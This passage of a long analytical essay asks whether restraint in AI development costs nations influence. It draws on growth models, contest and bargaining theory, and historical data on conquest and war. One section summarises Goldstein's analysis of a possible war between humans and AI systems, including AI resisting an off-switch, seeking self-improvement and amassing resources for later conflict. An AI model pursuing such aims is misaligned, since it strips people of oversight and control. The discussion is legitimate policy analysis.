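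| Cost of restraint | Steady growth, rival up tenfold | Steady growth, rival up a thousandfold | Accelerating growth, rival up tenfold | Accelerating growth, rival up a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% lower growth | 49.4% | 48.3% | 47.8% | 8.3% |
| 10% lower growth | 44.3% | 33.4% | 34.5% | 1.0% |
| 10% of output lost once, at the start | 47.4% | 47.4% | 32.1% | 0.9% |

In such a world, even a one-off loss is dangerous. A country that loses a tenth of its output has less than 1 per cent of the total by the time its rival has grown a thousandfold. Christiano's point that some advantages come only once is therefore little reassurance.

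However, the equation can't hold for long, because it makes output infinite after a finite time. At best, it describes a period between the arrival of highly capable AI and the point where growth runs into physical limits. It also describes sealed economies, and most of Davidson's essay is about what happens when they aren't sealed.

### Trade, copying and the limits of a lead

Countries that trade grow together, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else continued, the other three-quarters would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past half. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution,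 and he calculates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The precedent gives this only weak support, because Britain's share rose from about 1 per cent to about 8 and never came near half. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

A slow-growing country can protect itself by belonging to a large bloc. If it keeps trading with faster-growing partners, it can buy their machines, sell them what they lack, and share in some of their growth. Restraint is most dangerous for a country that its partners can do without.

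No country makes everything it needs, which gives trading partners a reason not to stop trading. Advanced chips, for example, depend on steps carried out by firms in many countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half after it. It could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw unless it got better terms. He expects that a determined leader might accept the loss, because if output was doubling every year or even every week, a few weeks of slower growth would matter little compared with dominance.

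Davidson considers copying the most serious obstacle. A leader has to discover new technologies, while followers can buy a product and take it apart, or read what its makers have published about it. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States during parts of the twentieth century by adopting technologies that already existed. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power the model used to answer, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

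Much of the new machinery might also stand outside the leading country. American AI systems could direct workers in German factories to build robots, and those robots, still in Germany, could build the next generation. To prevent this, the government would have to forbid American companies from making some of their most profitable sales. The United States would then hold a larger share of the world's wealth, but both it and the world would be poorer. Davidson doubts the United States would do this in ordinary circumstances. He thinks it more likely if a small group had seized power, or if an alliance wanted to outgrow authoritarian states and extended today's controls on exports of AI chips.

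How well followers can copy the leader will depend on which AI systems they can use. If German engineers can buy AI about as good as the leader's, it will speed up their imitation as much as it speeds up the leader's inventions. If they have no AI, or AI that is six months behind, while the leader's technology advances a hundred times faster than technology does today, the products they copy will already be obsolete. The form of a country's restraint therefore matters a good deal. A country that lets others try new technologies first can still copy the ones that work, but one that keeps the best AI out of its own laboratories may be unable to copy anything in time.

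Davidson's last objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. If 100 people hold equal parts of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer a rule that nobody ever breaks away. He says such a rule might fail because people take risks, AI might help a bloc's members make binding promises to one another, a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and a national government can stop part of its economy from splitting off. He finds the last two reasons especially convincing. Being ruthless would not save the losing 49, just as it would not save the outsiders in Taylor's number-naming game.

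Davidson tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort, or whether copying would defeat it. He is more doubtful that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company starting with $1 trillion of machinery would need nine doublings to overtake the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. If it had nine months before rivals caught up with its AI, its machinery would have to double every month. Davidson had earlier estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AI can do everything people can, although he later came to think faster doubling was more plausible.

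A lead in growth may also be temporary. Once the leader reaches the limits of technology, it stops growing and the others can catch up, unless it has already turned its lead into something lasting, such as control of the solar system's energy. So a restrained principal that falls far behind while growth is fast might recover most of its share, if everyone else leaves it alone until then.

### Feedback and catching up in RAND's model

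Davidson leaves open how strong copying would have to be to hold a leader back. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, examines this with a model of two blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much computing hardware they have to run it on. Apart from a temporary head start for the leader, the gaps change as follows:

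- change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap
- change in deployment gap = c × technology gap − r × deployment gap
- change in hardware gap = m × income gap − n × hardware gap

The gaps are logarithms of the ratio between leader and follower. When a is negative, copying closes the technology gap, and at −0.14 the gap halves in about five years. When a is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, which widens the gap further. r and n measure how quickly the follower catches up in deployment and hardware. In the model, deployment also slows when the leader tries to run more AI than its hardware can support.

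A gap can grow even when a is negative. Using AI widely teaches the leader how to improve it (b), and better AI is easier to put to use (c). If hardware is plentiful, the gap widens whenever b × c is greater than r times the speed at which copying closes the technology gap. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, b and c are both 0.9 and both closing speeds are 0.2. The products are 0.81 and 0.04, so the follower falls behind even though it copies quickly. When hardware is scarce, the leader's higher income pays for more of it, which lets the leader use more AI, learn more from it and earn more. A shortage of chips can therefore protect the leader, because the leader can afford to buy more and the follower can't.

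Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameter values drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of between 3 and 24 months. The blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs. Between 39 and 62 per cent of runs reached a hundredfold gap in income per person within 20 years, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. To open a gap that large in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. In the remaining runs the gap grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer. Longer head starts made hundredfold gaps more common but hardly changed how many runs converged.

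Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had self-reinforcing AI progress. Investment in hardware drove the gap in another 80, and learning from deployment drove it in the other two.

Sytsma also tested policies the follower could use to hold the leader back once the leader was five times richer. The strongest denial policies combined controls on advanced computing with limits on the leader's supply chains and new infrastructure. They averted 11.5 per cent of the hundredfold gaps in runs with self-reinforcing AI progress and 92.8 per cent in runs without it, though the higher figure is based on only about 80 runs. Policies that only restricted where the leader could sell and use its AI averted 0.8 and 19.3 per cent respectively, even at their strongest. Strong denial worked better when it began well before the fivefold gap, averting about a quarter of the hundredfold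 gaps in runs with self-reinforcing progress.

These percentages are shares of the parameter values that Sytsma chose to sample, not probabilities. He drew the parameter *a* uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about 62 per cent of draws. A positive value always makes the blocs diverge in this model. Well over half the runs were therefore bound to diverge, so the finding that most did is little evidence about the real world.

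The chance of a hundredfold gap depends heavily on the probability given to self-reinforcing progress. About 78 per cent of the runs with a positive value reached such a gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the rest. Someone who gave self-reinforcing progress a one in ten chance and accepted the rest of the model would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 per cent.

The upper end of the range, 0.5, is also doubtful. Sytsma gets it by estimating how much the logarithmic technology gap would widen in a year if the leader automated AI research. The model then uses this number as a, the rate at which an existing gap compounds. The two quantities are equal only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good as the other bloc's. Taking technology alone, a lead of 1 per cent grows over 20 years to 8 per cent if a is 0.1, and to about 55-fold if a is 0.3. If a is 0.5,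 the ratio between the two blocs has 96 digits, which can't describe any real economy. Sytsma notes that the gap would level off at a very large but finite size if catching up became easier as the gap widened.

The study is more useful for showing which facts matter. If AI advances speed up further advances much faster than followers can copy them, a small early delay may be almost impossible to make up. Otherwise, a follower has years to respond, and even late action can work. Sytsma suggests that governments prepare for "rapid response rather than deliberative optimization", which would put a principal that deliberates slowly at a disadvantage. But his model can show only the disadvantages of caution, because it assumes that AI systems do what their operators intend and never escape their control, which leaves no accidents for caution to prevent.

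### Growth as a reason to fight

*When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict* (Delgado-Vega and Lee, 2024) describes conditions in which growth causes conflict, whereas optimists hope that more growth will mean less conflict. In the paper's model, two parties own shares of a pie. In each round, each party either adds a fixed amount to the pie or tries to take a fixed fraction of it from the other. If both try to take, neither gains and the pie stops growing.

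Suppose a contribution adds one unit to the pie and a successful grab moves a sixteenth of the pie to the grabber. A party with half the pie gains half a unit by contributing. When the pie is small, a sixteenth of it is less than half a unit, so both parties contribute. Once the pie has grown to about eight units, grabbing gains a party more, and they fight over shares forever. Delgado-Vega and Lee prove that patience doesn't prevent this. Each party can threaten to stop cooperating if the other grabs, but the growth they would lose by fighting stays the same as the pie grows, while the gain from a grab keeps rising.

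The party with the smaller share starts grabbing first because it gains less from contributing. The larger party keeps growing the pie for a while, losing share to the smaller one, until it starts to fight too. A restrained party that never fought would fare much worse. If it began with half the pie and kept contributing while its rival took a sixteenth of the whole pie from it each round, it would have nothing left after eight rounds, even though the pie had grown throughout.

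This result depends on each contribution adding a fixed amount. If the economy grew by a percentage instead, contributions would add more as it got larger, so contributing and grabbing would become more valuable at the same pace. A larger economy would not by itself make anyone more inclined to fight over it.

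## When does a conflict settle everything?

In Delgado-Vega and Lee's model, a successful grab always moves the same fraction of the pie. In most conflicts the gain depends on how much each side puts into fighting, and economists describe this with a contest success function. The most common one gives side 1 a share of:

F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

F1 and F2 are the two sides' fighting efforts. The exponent m, the decisiveness of the contest, determines how strongly a small advantage in effort raises the winner's share.

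Suppose a restrained side spends 10 per cent of its 60 units of resources on arms, while its rival spends 20 per cent of its 40 units. Their efforts are then 6 and 8. The restrained side's share is about 43 per cent if m is 1, 24 per cent if m is 4 and 5 per cent if m is 10. If it had also spent 20 per cent, the efforts would have been 12 and 8, and its share would have been 60, 84 and 98 per cent respectively. Restraint therefore lowers its share by 17 points in the least decisive of these contests and by 93 points in the most decisive.

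High decisiveness also makes the loss easy to avoid. If the restrained side spent 8 units instead of 6, it would get half, whatever the value of m. If it spent 9, it would get 76 per cent when m is 10. More spending can also make up for restraint about methods. If a rule requiring human approval makes a country's weapons a tenth less effective, an 11 per cent larger arms budget offsets the difference. But a larger budget doesn't help where nothing can substitute for speed.

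Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the formula can be read in two ways. The 43 per cent may be a side's share of the prize or its chance of winning the whole prize. On the second reading, even a contest with m = 1 is decisive, because the loser keeps nothing. The exponent m then measures how little luck affects who wins. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) explains that a higher m means less noise in the outcome, and that as m grows without limit the larger force becomes certain to win. The weaker side in a winner-takes-all war therefore has a better chance when m is low.

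Nobody has a good figure for m. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate a contest success function from data. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, suggests, without giving a figure, that m was higher in the Thirty Years' War, with its large armies and artillery, than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe. Nobody knows how high m would be in wars between AI-run forces.

The formula is also harsh on anyone who refuses to arm at all, since a side with no arms gets nothing as soon as its rival has any. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two efforts:

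share of side 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k(F2 − F1)))

Here k has the same role as m. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more spends about 66, while the other does best by spending nothing and still keeps 6.7 per cent. He thought this version suited wars where there are refuges, information is poor and the victors are tired, so finding and seizing everything is too much trouble.

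The choice between the two formulas matters when an economy is growing. With efforts of 6 and 8 and k at 0.04, the difference formula gives the restrained side 48 per cent. If both sides' arms grow a hundredfold, to 600 and 800, that share falls to 0.03 per cent, while the shares under the ratio formula stay the same. This assumes that one extra unit of arms counts for as much in a huge war as in a small one, which is doubtful. But if anything like it is true, a gap in military spending that is harmless now could become fatal to the restrained side as both economies grow.

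### Why the poorer side often arms more

There is a reason to expect a poorer rival to spend a larger fraction of its resources on arms. Suppose each side divides its resources between arms and useful goods, and the contest then divides all the goods. The poorer side gives up little by arming, because most of the goods it hopes to win come from its rival. Hirshleifer called the result the paradox of power. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if the two sides are equally productive, each ends up with the same quantity of arms:

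arms of each side = m/(m + 1) × average resources

With resources of 60 and 40 and m at 1, each side spends 25 units on arms. That is 42 per cent of the richer side's resources and 62.5 per cent of the poorer side's. They split the remaining 50 units of goods equally, so the richer side loses its whole advantage. Caruso, in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, analyses the same case and finds that incomes end up equal unless one side starts with more than three times the other's resources. Beyond that point, the poorer side puts everything into arms and still narrows the gap.

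A side that won't join in does worse. If it stuck to 6 units of arms, its rival would do best to spend about 18, and the restrained side would keep about a quarter of the goods. It would consume 18.5 units instead of 25. Its share would fall by half but its consumption by only about a quarter, because less of the total would go into weapons.

The paradox weakens as decisiveness rises. *The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008) concludes that the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough. In the example, the poorer side has to put all 40 of its units into arms once decisiveness, m, reaches 4. If m is 10, the poorer side would spend more if it could, and the richer side spends 44 units and wins 72 per cent of the 16 units of goods that remain. Wealth is then an advantage, though the two sides have spent most of their combined wealth on arms.

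Higher productivity can reduce a country's power. A country that is good at making useful goods gives up more of them for each weapon, so it has a reason to make fewer weapons. By Skaperdas's formula, if m is 1 and one country is twice as productive as the other, the more productive country makes about 71 per cent as many arms as its rival and gets 41 per cent of the total. He warns against taking this literally, because it doesn't hold for every kind of production. It also seems unlikely to hold for AI, which would probably improve weapons factories as much as other factories. The models also exaggerate arms budgets, because they treat everything anyone produces as open to capture. Still, they give reason to doubt that whoever has the larger economy can count on having the larger say.

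### When rivals can coexist

A single contest matters less if the loser can recover before the next one. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) found that rivals with no authority above them can go on fighting and producing side by side only if fighting has strongly diminishing returns (a low m) and each side's income stays above what it needs to survive. Otherwise the arrangement collapses, either into a hierarchy or into what he called "amorphy", in which nobody holds on to resources long enough to defend them. The version in a later book (Hirshleifer, 2009) gives the example of fish in the open sea, which eat as they go and don't defend territories.

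In Hirshleifer's model, coexistence breaks down when m is above about 1. A simpler case shows why. Suppose each contest divides all resources, both sides put the same fraction of what they get into the next contest, and one side starts with 60 per cent. If m is 2, that side's share rises to 69 per cent, then 84, then 96. If m is 0.5, its share falls to 55 per cent, then 53, and continues towards 50. If m is 1, its share stays at 60 per cent.

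The same threshold determines how much a side loses through restraint over many contests. In the table, two sides start out equal, but the restrained side's arms are a tenth less effective in every contest.

| Decisiveness (m) | Restrained side's share after one contest | After five contests | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48.7% | 47.5% | 47.4% |
| 0.9 | 47.6% | 40.4% | 27.9% |
| 1 | 47.4% | 37.1% | 0% |
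| 2 | 44.8% | 0.1% | 0% |

After one contest, the four cases look almost alike. When m is below 1, the restrained side's loss over repeated contests is limited, because a weakened side gets more from each unit of effort than its stronger rival does. When m is 1, the restrained side's odds shrink by a tenth with each contest, as they would under a steady handicap in growth. When m is above 1, each defeat makes the next one worse. An optimist about restraint can therefore accept endless conflict as long as it isn't very decisive, but if m is 2, a modest handicap is enough to lose everything.

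De Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found coexistence in simulations with thousands of players. Their paper, *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, focuses on contests where m is below one, which the researchers call "poor-rewarding" (the rest are "rich-rewarding"). In these contests, players who produce wealth could survive alongside players who only fight over it, provided that the stakes in each fight were large enough.

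Hirshleifer treated each side as a single actor. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, modelled groups whose members would each rather let others fight, and found that production and fighting can then coexist even when m is well above one, although the balance becomes easier to upset. This reluctance to fight may have kept many rivalries from reaching a final result, but it would presumably be absent in an army of AI systems that all obeyed one principal.

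### How strength divides influence in peacetime

War wastes resources, so two sides that agree about their chances should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. The political scientist James Fearon built a bargaining model on this point in 1995, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies it to AI. Let p be side A's chance of winning and d the fraction of resources that the war would destroy. A expects p(1 − d) from fighting and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). Both therefore prefer any settlement that gives A a share between these limits:

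p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

If the odds are even and war would destroy a fifth of everything, each side expects 40 per cent from fighting, and any settlement that gives A between 40 and 60 per cent is better for both. If A's chance of winning rises to 70 per cent, that range moves to between 56 and 76 per cent, so B has to give up influence even without a war.

A peaceful century is therefore weak evidence that conflict doesn't matter. When m is 4, the restrained side, with 6 units of arms against 8, has a 24 per cent chance of winning a war. If the two sides avoid war and split the savings, it gets about 29 per cent. It would have got about 77 per cent if it had matched its rival's rate of spending. An observer would see two countries trading and signing treaties in both cases.

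The more a war would destroy, the less a side's arms affect its share of a settlement. Skaperdas shows that under the standard bargaining rules, a side's share is (1 − d)p + d/2, where p is its chance of winning a war and d is the fraction the war would destroy. If war would destroy four-fifths of everything, the restrained side's share rises from 29 to 45 per cent, because both sides mainly want to avoid the war. The restrained side gets this protection only if both sides care equally about the destruction. In Wei Dai's button game, the side that minded destruction less won everything.

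The rule for dividing things also affects how much countries arm. In another of Skaperdas's examples, 100 units are at stake and war would destroy 20 of them. If the sides expect to fight, each spends 20 units on arms. If they expect to settle in proportion to their chances of winning, each spends 25, because there is more left to divide. If they expect to split the 20 units saved by avoiding war, each spends 20. He concludes that norms against threats can reduce arming even though nobody enforces them. A restrained state has another reason to want such norms, since they reduce what it loses by having fewer weapons. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) warns that a state that arms to deter a rival gets less out of the status quo, because it has to pay for the arms, and that this can in turn make everyone less secure.

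### Why a fast shift in power can start a war

Settlements fail when the sides disagree about who would win. If each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of everything, each expects to get 56 per cent of the original total by fighting, and no settlement can give both of them that much.

They can also fail when both sides know the odds exactly. The political scientist Robert Powell analysed war as a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some bargain to war, but one of them can't be trusted to keep it. A changing balance of power often causes this problem. Suppose influence worth 100 is at stake in this decade and again in the next. A war now would destroy a fifth of this decade's 100 and give the winner the remaining 80, plus all of the next decade's 100. The declining side has an 80 per cent chance of winning today, so it values war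 at 0.8 × (80 + 100) = 144.

Now suppose the declining side's chance of winning will fall to 10 per cent by the next decade. Its rival could then get 0.9 × 80 = 72 by fighting, leaving at most 28 for the declining side. Even if the rival gave up everything in this decade, peace would be worth at most 128 to the declining side. That is less than it expects from a war now, so it fights. The rival would promise a better deal for the next decade, since it expects only 36 from a war now, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong.

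The two sides can avoid war if the shift is smaller. If the declining side's chance of winning will fall only to 60 per cent, it can count on at least 48 in the next decade, because it could get that much by fighting then. The rival can therefore keep the peace by offering slightly more than 96 in this decade, and it still does better than it would in a war.

Caution can therefore be useful for reasons other than preventing accidents. A rising power that slows its AI programme gives its neighbours less reason to attack while they still can. A declining power does not benefit from restraint in this way, because if everyone knows that it will not fight, it can no longer win concessions by threatening to.

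War can be tempting even when power isn't shifting, because it may settle things permanently. Skaperdas gives an example with two equal states and two periods. In each period there are 100 units to divide and each state spends 20 on arms. If they settle, each has 30 left. A war destroys 20 units, so each expects only 20 in the period when they fight. But the winner then has all 100 units of the next period and no longer needs arms, which gives each state an expected 50. If a unit in the next period is worth δ units now, war is better for both when:

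20 + 50δ > 30 + 30δ

This is true when δ is more than a half, or more than a third if the rivalry would otherwise go on for ever. Patience leads to war here, whereas in many theories it supports cooperation because patient parties don't want to lose future goodwill. This is a problem for Christiano's way of counting, which gives nearly all the weight to the very long run. People who share his concern for the distant future, but not his scruples, might think one terrible war is worth fighting to end the competition. The result holds only if the loser can never recover and the winner can really disarm, and few victories have been that complete.

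AI systems that obey their states could make peace harder or easier to keep. The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay on a personal site, argues that software is easy to copy and can attack without being seen, which makes aggression easier and a non-aggression pact hard to enforce. But if one state's AI improved much faster than the others', the essay predicts that war would become less likely, because no rival could resist. By Fearon's reasoning, that would be the worst case for the other states, because a rival with no chance of winning has no bargaining power and the leader could take nearly everything without a war.

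### Would AI make plunder pay?

The economist Garett Jones is more hopeful. He argues that powerful countries mostly trade with their weaker neighbours, instead of destroying them and taking what they have, because they gain more from trade than from war. In his view, the same should be true of a superintelligent AI and humanity, even though the gap in power would be much greater.

One reply is that the argument works only while human labour is the main source of value. The United States could probably defeat Mexico, but most of what Mexico produces comes from the work of its people. An invader would kill or drive away many of those workers and struggle to control the rest. Once AI can do all the work, wages fall towards the cost of running an AI, and people live mainly on income from property. Land, minerals and machines are much easier to seize than willing labour, and the conqueror could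 use copies of its own AI systems to work them.

Suppose trade with a weaker neighbour is worth 10 units a year, and holding its territory by force would cost 15 a year. If the neighbour's land and machines yield 20 a year without its people's cooperation, conquest nets 5 and trade is better. If AI raises that yield to 90, conquest nets 75 and is better than trade. This is consistent with the principle of comparative advantage, which shows why a strong party gains by trading with a weak one that keeps its resources, but not why the strong party should let it keep them.

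The reply leaves out the possibility that the neighbour uses its own AI for defence. If that raised the cost of occupation from 15 to 85, conquest would bring in only 5 and trade would again be more profitable. A population can be safe because it is useful or because it is hard to rob, and automation directly removes only the first protection. The reply is most convincing for people who have property but no means of defending it, and much less so for a country that has modern weapons or could wreck its own mines and factories before losing them.

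A conqueror that can replace a country's people will care about how much the land would yield under its own management. A restrained country that keeps its people in charge of production is therefore no safer from such a conqueror, even though much of its current output depends on their consent.

Trade has an uncertain effect even today. Skaperdas describes models in which opening a country to trade makes it poorer, because the parties spend more on fighting over resources such as oil or diamonds when foreign buyers will pay well for them. If an AI economy needed huge amounts of energy and metal, much ordinary land might become that kind of resource.

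### Could humans and AIs keep the peace?

Goldstein asks whether people and AI systems with conflicting aims would settle or fight. He limits the question to AI systems about as powerful as humanity. If they were far stronger, he thinks, bargaining theory would not apply, just as it doesn't apply to people stepping on anthills. When the two sides are about equally powerful, he expects the common causes of war to be unusually strong.

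The two sides would find it hard to agree on the odds. A test score doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, nobody has experience of such wars, and neither side could be sure which weapons would work on the other. Biological weapons, for example, are useless against software. People may also be overconfident. Someone who thinks AI systems will always be docile will put the human chance of victory at 100 per cent and see no reason to bargain.

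AI systems also improve quickly and sometimes suddenly, which creates the problem of a fast shift in power. Goldstein adds that some of the main things being negotiated would themselves be sources of power. An AI that wins the right to improve itself will be stronger in the next round of bargaining, and one that accepts an off-switch will be weaker. Even a compromise that allows a little self-improvement shifts power a little, so these disputes are harder to settle than disputes over money.

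He also doubts that the two sides could keep a war limited. In his game, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Both sides do better if the war stays limited, but a side should choose limited war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies have often kept wars limited by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no civilians or cities that people could spare in return for the same treatment, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

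The anthill comparison shows that Goldstein's analysis depends on what the weaker side can do. In Fearon's model, a weak party gets something because the stronger side would suffer losses or take risks by fighting it. This holds even if the weak party's cooperation is worthless, as long as it can still do damage. The end of human labour would therefore weaken Goldstein's analysis less than Jones's argument, but the analysis gives no reason to expect anything for people who are both useless to AI systems and unable to hurt them.

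Peter Salib and Goldstein have proposed that governments give AI systems legal rights to own property and make contracts. An AI could then earn money by trading with people and would have something to lose from a war. This makes peace more valuable without changing what the AI wants. Goldstein presents the idea as one of several remedies, along with better measurement of what AI systems can do, limits on how fast they improve, and a place for them in democratic institutions.

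The proposal depends heavily on how long people have something to sell. Suppose AI systems would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war that destroyed a fifth of everything. If trade adds nothing and both sides split the savings from peace, people end up with 18 per cent of the total. If trade enlarges the total by a tenth, they get about 21 per cent of the larger total. Rights make war less attractive, but the terms of the peace still mostly reflect who would win. The extra 3 points disappear if AI systems stop needing anything from people, who would then have to rely on what they could withhold, such as land, electricity or the enforcement of contracts.

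Rights could also help cause the shift in power that they are meant to make safe. An AI that is allowed to keep its earnings can spend them on chips, energy and allies, so each year of profitable trade might improve its odds in a later war. Goldstein's limit on the growth of capabilities would slow this, but a state that imposed the limit on its own AI systems would be at a disadvantage against rivals that did not.

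## How much of past power was settled by war?

In contest models, conflict can settle everything or very little, depending on how decisive it is. History gives some idea of how often it has settled a lot. Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, calculates that Europeans conquered 84 per cent of the globe between 1492 and 1914, so steady growth was far from the main source of long-run influence over those four centuries.

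The 84 per cent is a share of land, so a square kilometre of Siberia counts as much as one in Bengal, which exaggerates how many people the conquests affected. It includes territory held by descendants of Europeans, as Publishers Weekly's review of the book notes, so the United States counts even though no European state governed it by 1914. But the figure leaves out informal control. Turchin, in a blog review of the same book, notes that countries in the remaining 16 per cent, such as China and the Ottoman Empire, were not truly independent. Britain had forced its terms on China in two Opium Wars without making it a colony.

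Europeans already controlled 35 per cent of the globe in 1800, when the Industrial Revolution was scarcely under way in Britain and had not reached the rest of Europe. They therefore held about two-fifths of their 1914 territory before industrial growth could have helped them much. *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* opens by rejecting the view that the conquests were a by-product of growth, which gave industrial countries steamships and repeating rifles. Hoffman argues instead that European rulers fought one another constantly and became unusually good at it.

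War also decided who held power within Europe. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) compared maps of European borders with records of conflict from 1490 to 1790, and found that warfare played a crucial part in how states expanded. States that gained land through war also tended to gain more later, which would be consistent with each victory making the next one easier.

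### States that disappeared

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts states instead of land. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), she counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, about 43 states died, an average of one every three years. About a quarter of all states died violently at some point. Fazal's *State Death* reports that half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. Some of them joined a larger neighbour by agreement, so this figure doesn't measure conquest alone.

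This method gives every state the same weight. Prussia's annexation of the kingdom of Hanover in 1866 counts as one state death, as does Japan's annexation of Korea in 1910. Lists of states also often omit places that the great powers never formally recognised. Fazal describes how Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab and Sindh but never opened diplomatic missions there, and often invaded later. Gleditsch, a conflict researcher, describes a newer book by Douglas Lemke that also tracks groups controlling territory without recognition. A count without such groups leaves out much of what Hoffman's figure includes.

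Fazal found that about half of the states that had died violently since 1816 were later restored. Poland also returned, in 1918, after Austria, Prussia and Russia had divided up the last of it in 1795. No Polish state had any influence for those 123 years, so an observer in 1850 would have wrongly called the conflict decisive.

Poland's misfortune had more to do with its position than with its conduct. Fazal (2004) argued in *State Death in the International System* that states caught between two rivals are especially likely to die, because each rival fears that the other will take the land first. A buffer state might face this danger whether or not it was scrupulous, so a high rate of state death is good evidence that conflict settled a lot but weak evidence that restraint harmed the states that practiced it.

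### Conquest since 1945

Since the Second World War, states have seldom conquered other states whole, but they have continued to take parts of them. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) finds that attempts to seize part of a country remained far more common than earlier researchers had recognised. Before 1945, a challenger often started a war and then occupied a large territory. Today it more often seizes a small region, preferably one with few people and no garrison, and hopes the other state will decide the region isn't worth a war. Altman's data now cover 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to New Books Network's summary of his 2026 book, *Taking Territory*.

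Counting attempts at conquest can overstate its importance, because seizing an empty island counts as much as seizing a province. In 2022 The Economist counted people instead, using the Correlates of War data, a long-running academic record of conflict. In a typical decade between 1850 and 1940, perhaps 1 per cent of the world's population came under new rulers through conquest. Over the four decades before 2022 as a whole, leaving out Ukraine, the figure was less than 0.001 per cent. The rate per decade therefore fell at least 4,000-fold.

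The Economist's count leaves out control that stops short of annexation. After the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it installed a friendlier government and claimed no land, and Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia from 1978. The count also leaves out concessions that a weaker state makes because it expects to lose a war. Influence gained through force has therefore probably fallen less than conquest has.

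### Do a few wars dominate?

Battle deaths are easier to count than influence, and about four-fifths of those in wars between states from 1823 to 2003 occurred in the two World Wars. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed the 95 such wars listed in the Correlates of War dataset. The dataset records roughly 32 million battle deaths in all, including 16,634,907 in the Second World War, about half the total, and about 8.6 million in the First.

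These figures from the Correlates of War project count only armed personnel who died in combat or from injuries or diseases resulting from the war, as *HCD codebook v1* (2023) explains. They exclude murdered civilians, including the victims of the Holocaust. They also exclude civil wars and most colonial wars, which the project lists separately, so the 95 wars do not include China's Taiping Rebellion, which may have killed 20 million people or more.

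Clauset found that the sizes of the larger wars, those with at least 7,061 battle deaths, are consistent with a power law:

chance that a war kills at least x people ∝ x^(−0.53)

Under this rule, wars that are at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. Because death tolls rise faster than frequency falls, the one or two deadliest wars can kill more people than all the others combined. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Clauset illustrates it by imagining that the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking down a line of these people would pass long runs of tiny ones and could easily conclude that giants no longer existed.

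Long periods without a great war may be just as misleading. In 1857 the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle thought wars were becoming less frequent, and cited Britain's nearly forty years of peace before the Crimean War. Both World Wars began within the next 83 years.

Clauset used simulations to test whether chance could explain the relative peace since 1945. He kept the dates on which the 95 wars began and drew the size of each at random from the historical list, so the chance that a war would be large never changed. He counted a war as large if it had more than 26,625 battle deaths, as about a quarter did. Only five large wars began between 1940 and 2003, compared with ten between 1914 and 1939. But 62 per cent of the simulated histories also contained a period at least as long as 1940 to 2003 with no more than five large wars. Clauset calculates that if large wars keep starting at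 the post-war rate, the peace will not be statistically distinguishable from luck until about the end of this century.

The absence since 1945 of a war as deadly as the Second World War is only weak evidence that the danger of one has fallen. Clauset estimates that, if the danger is constant, a century has a 43 per cent chance of containing a war at least that deadly. The 81 years since 1945 would then have had about a 63 per cent chance of passing without one. If the danger had fallen to a tenth of its old level, that chance would have been about 96 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of a tenfold fall at roughly 60 per cent. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting research, therefore slightly overstates the case when it concludes that a few decades of relative peace "means nothing statistically".

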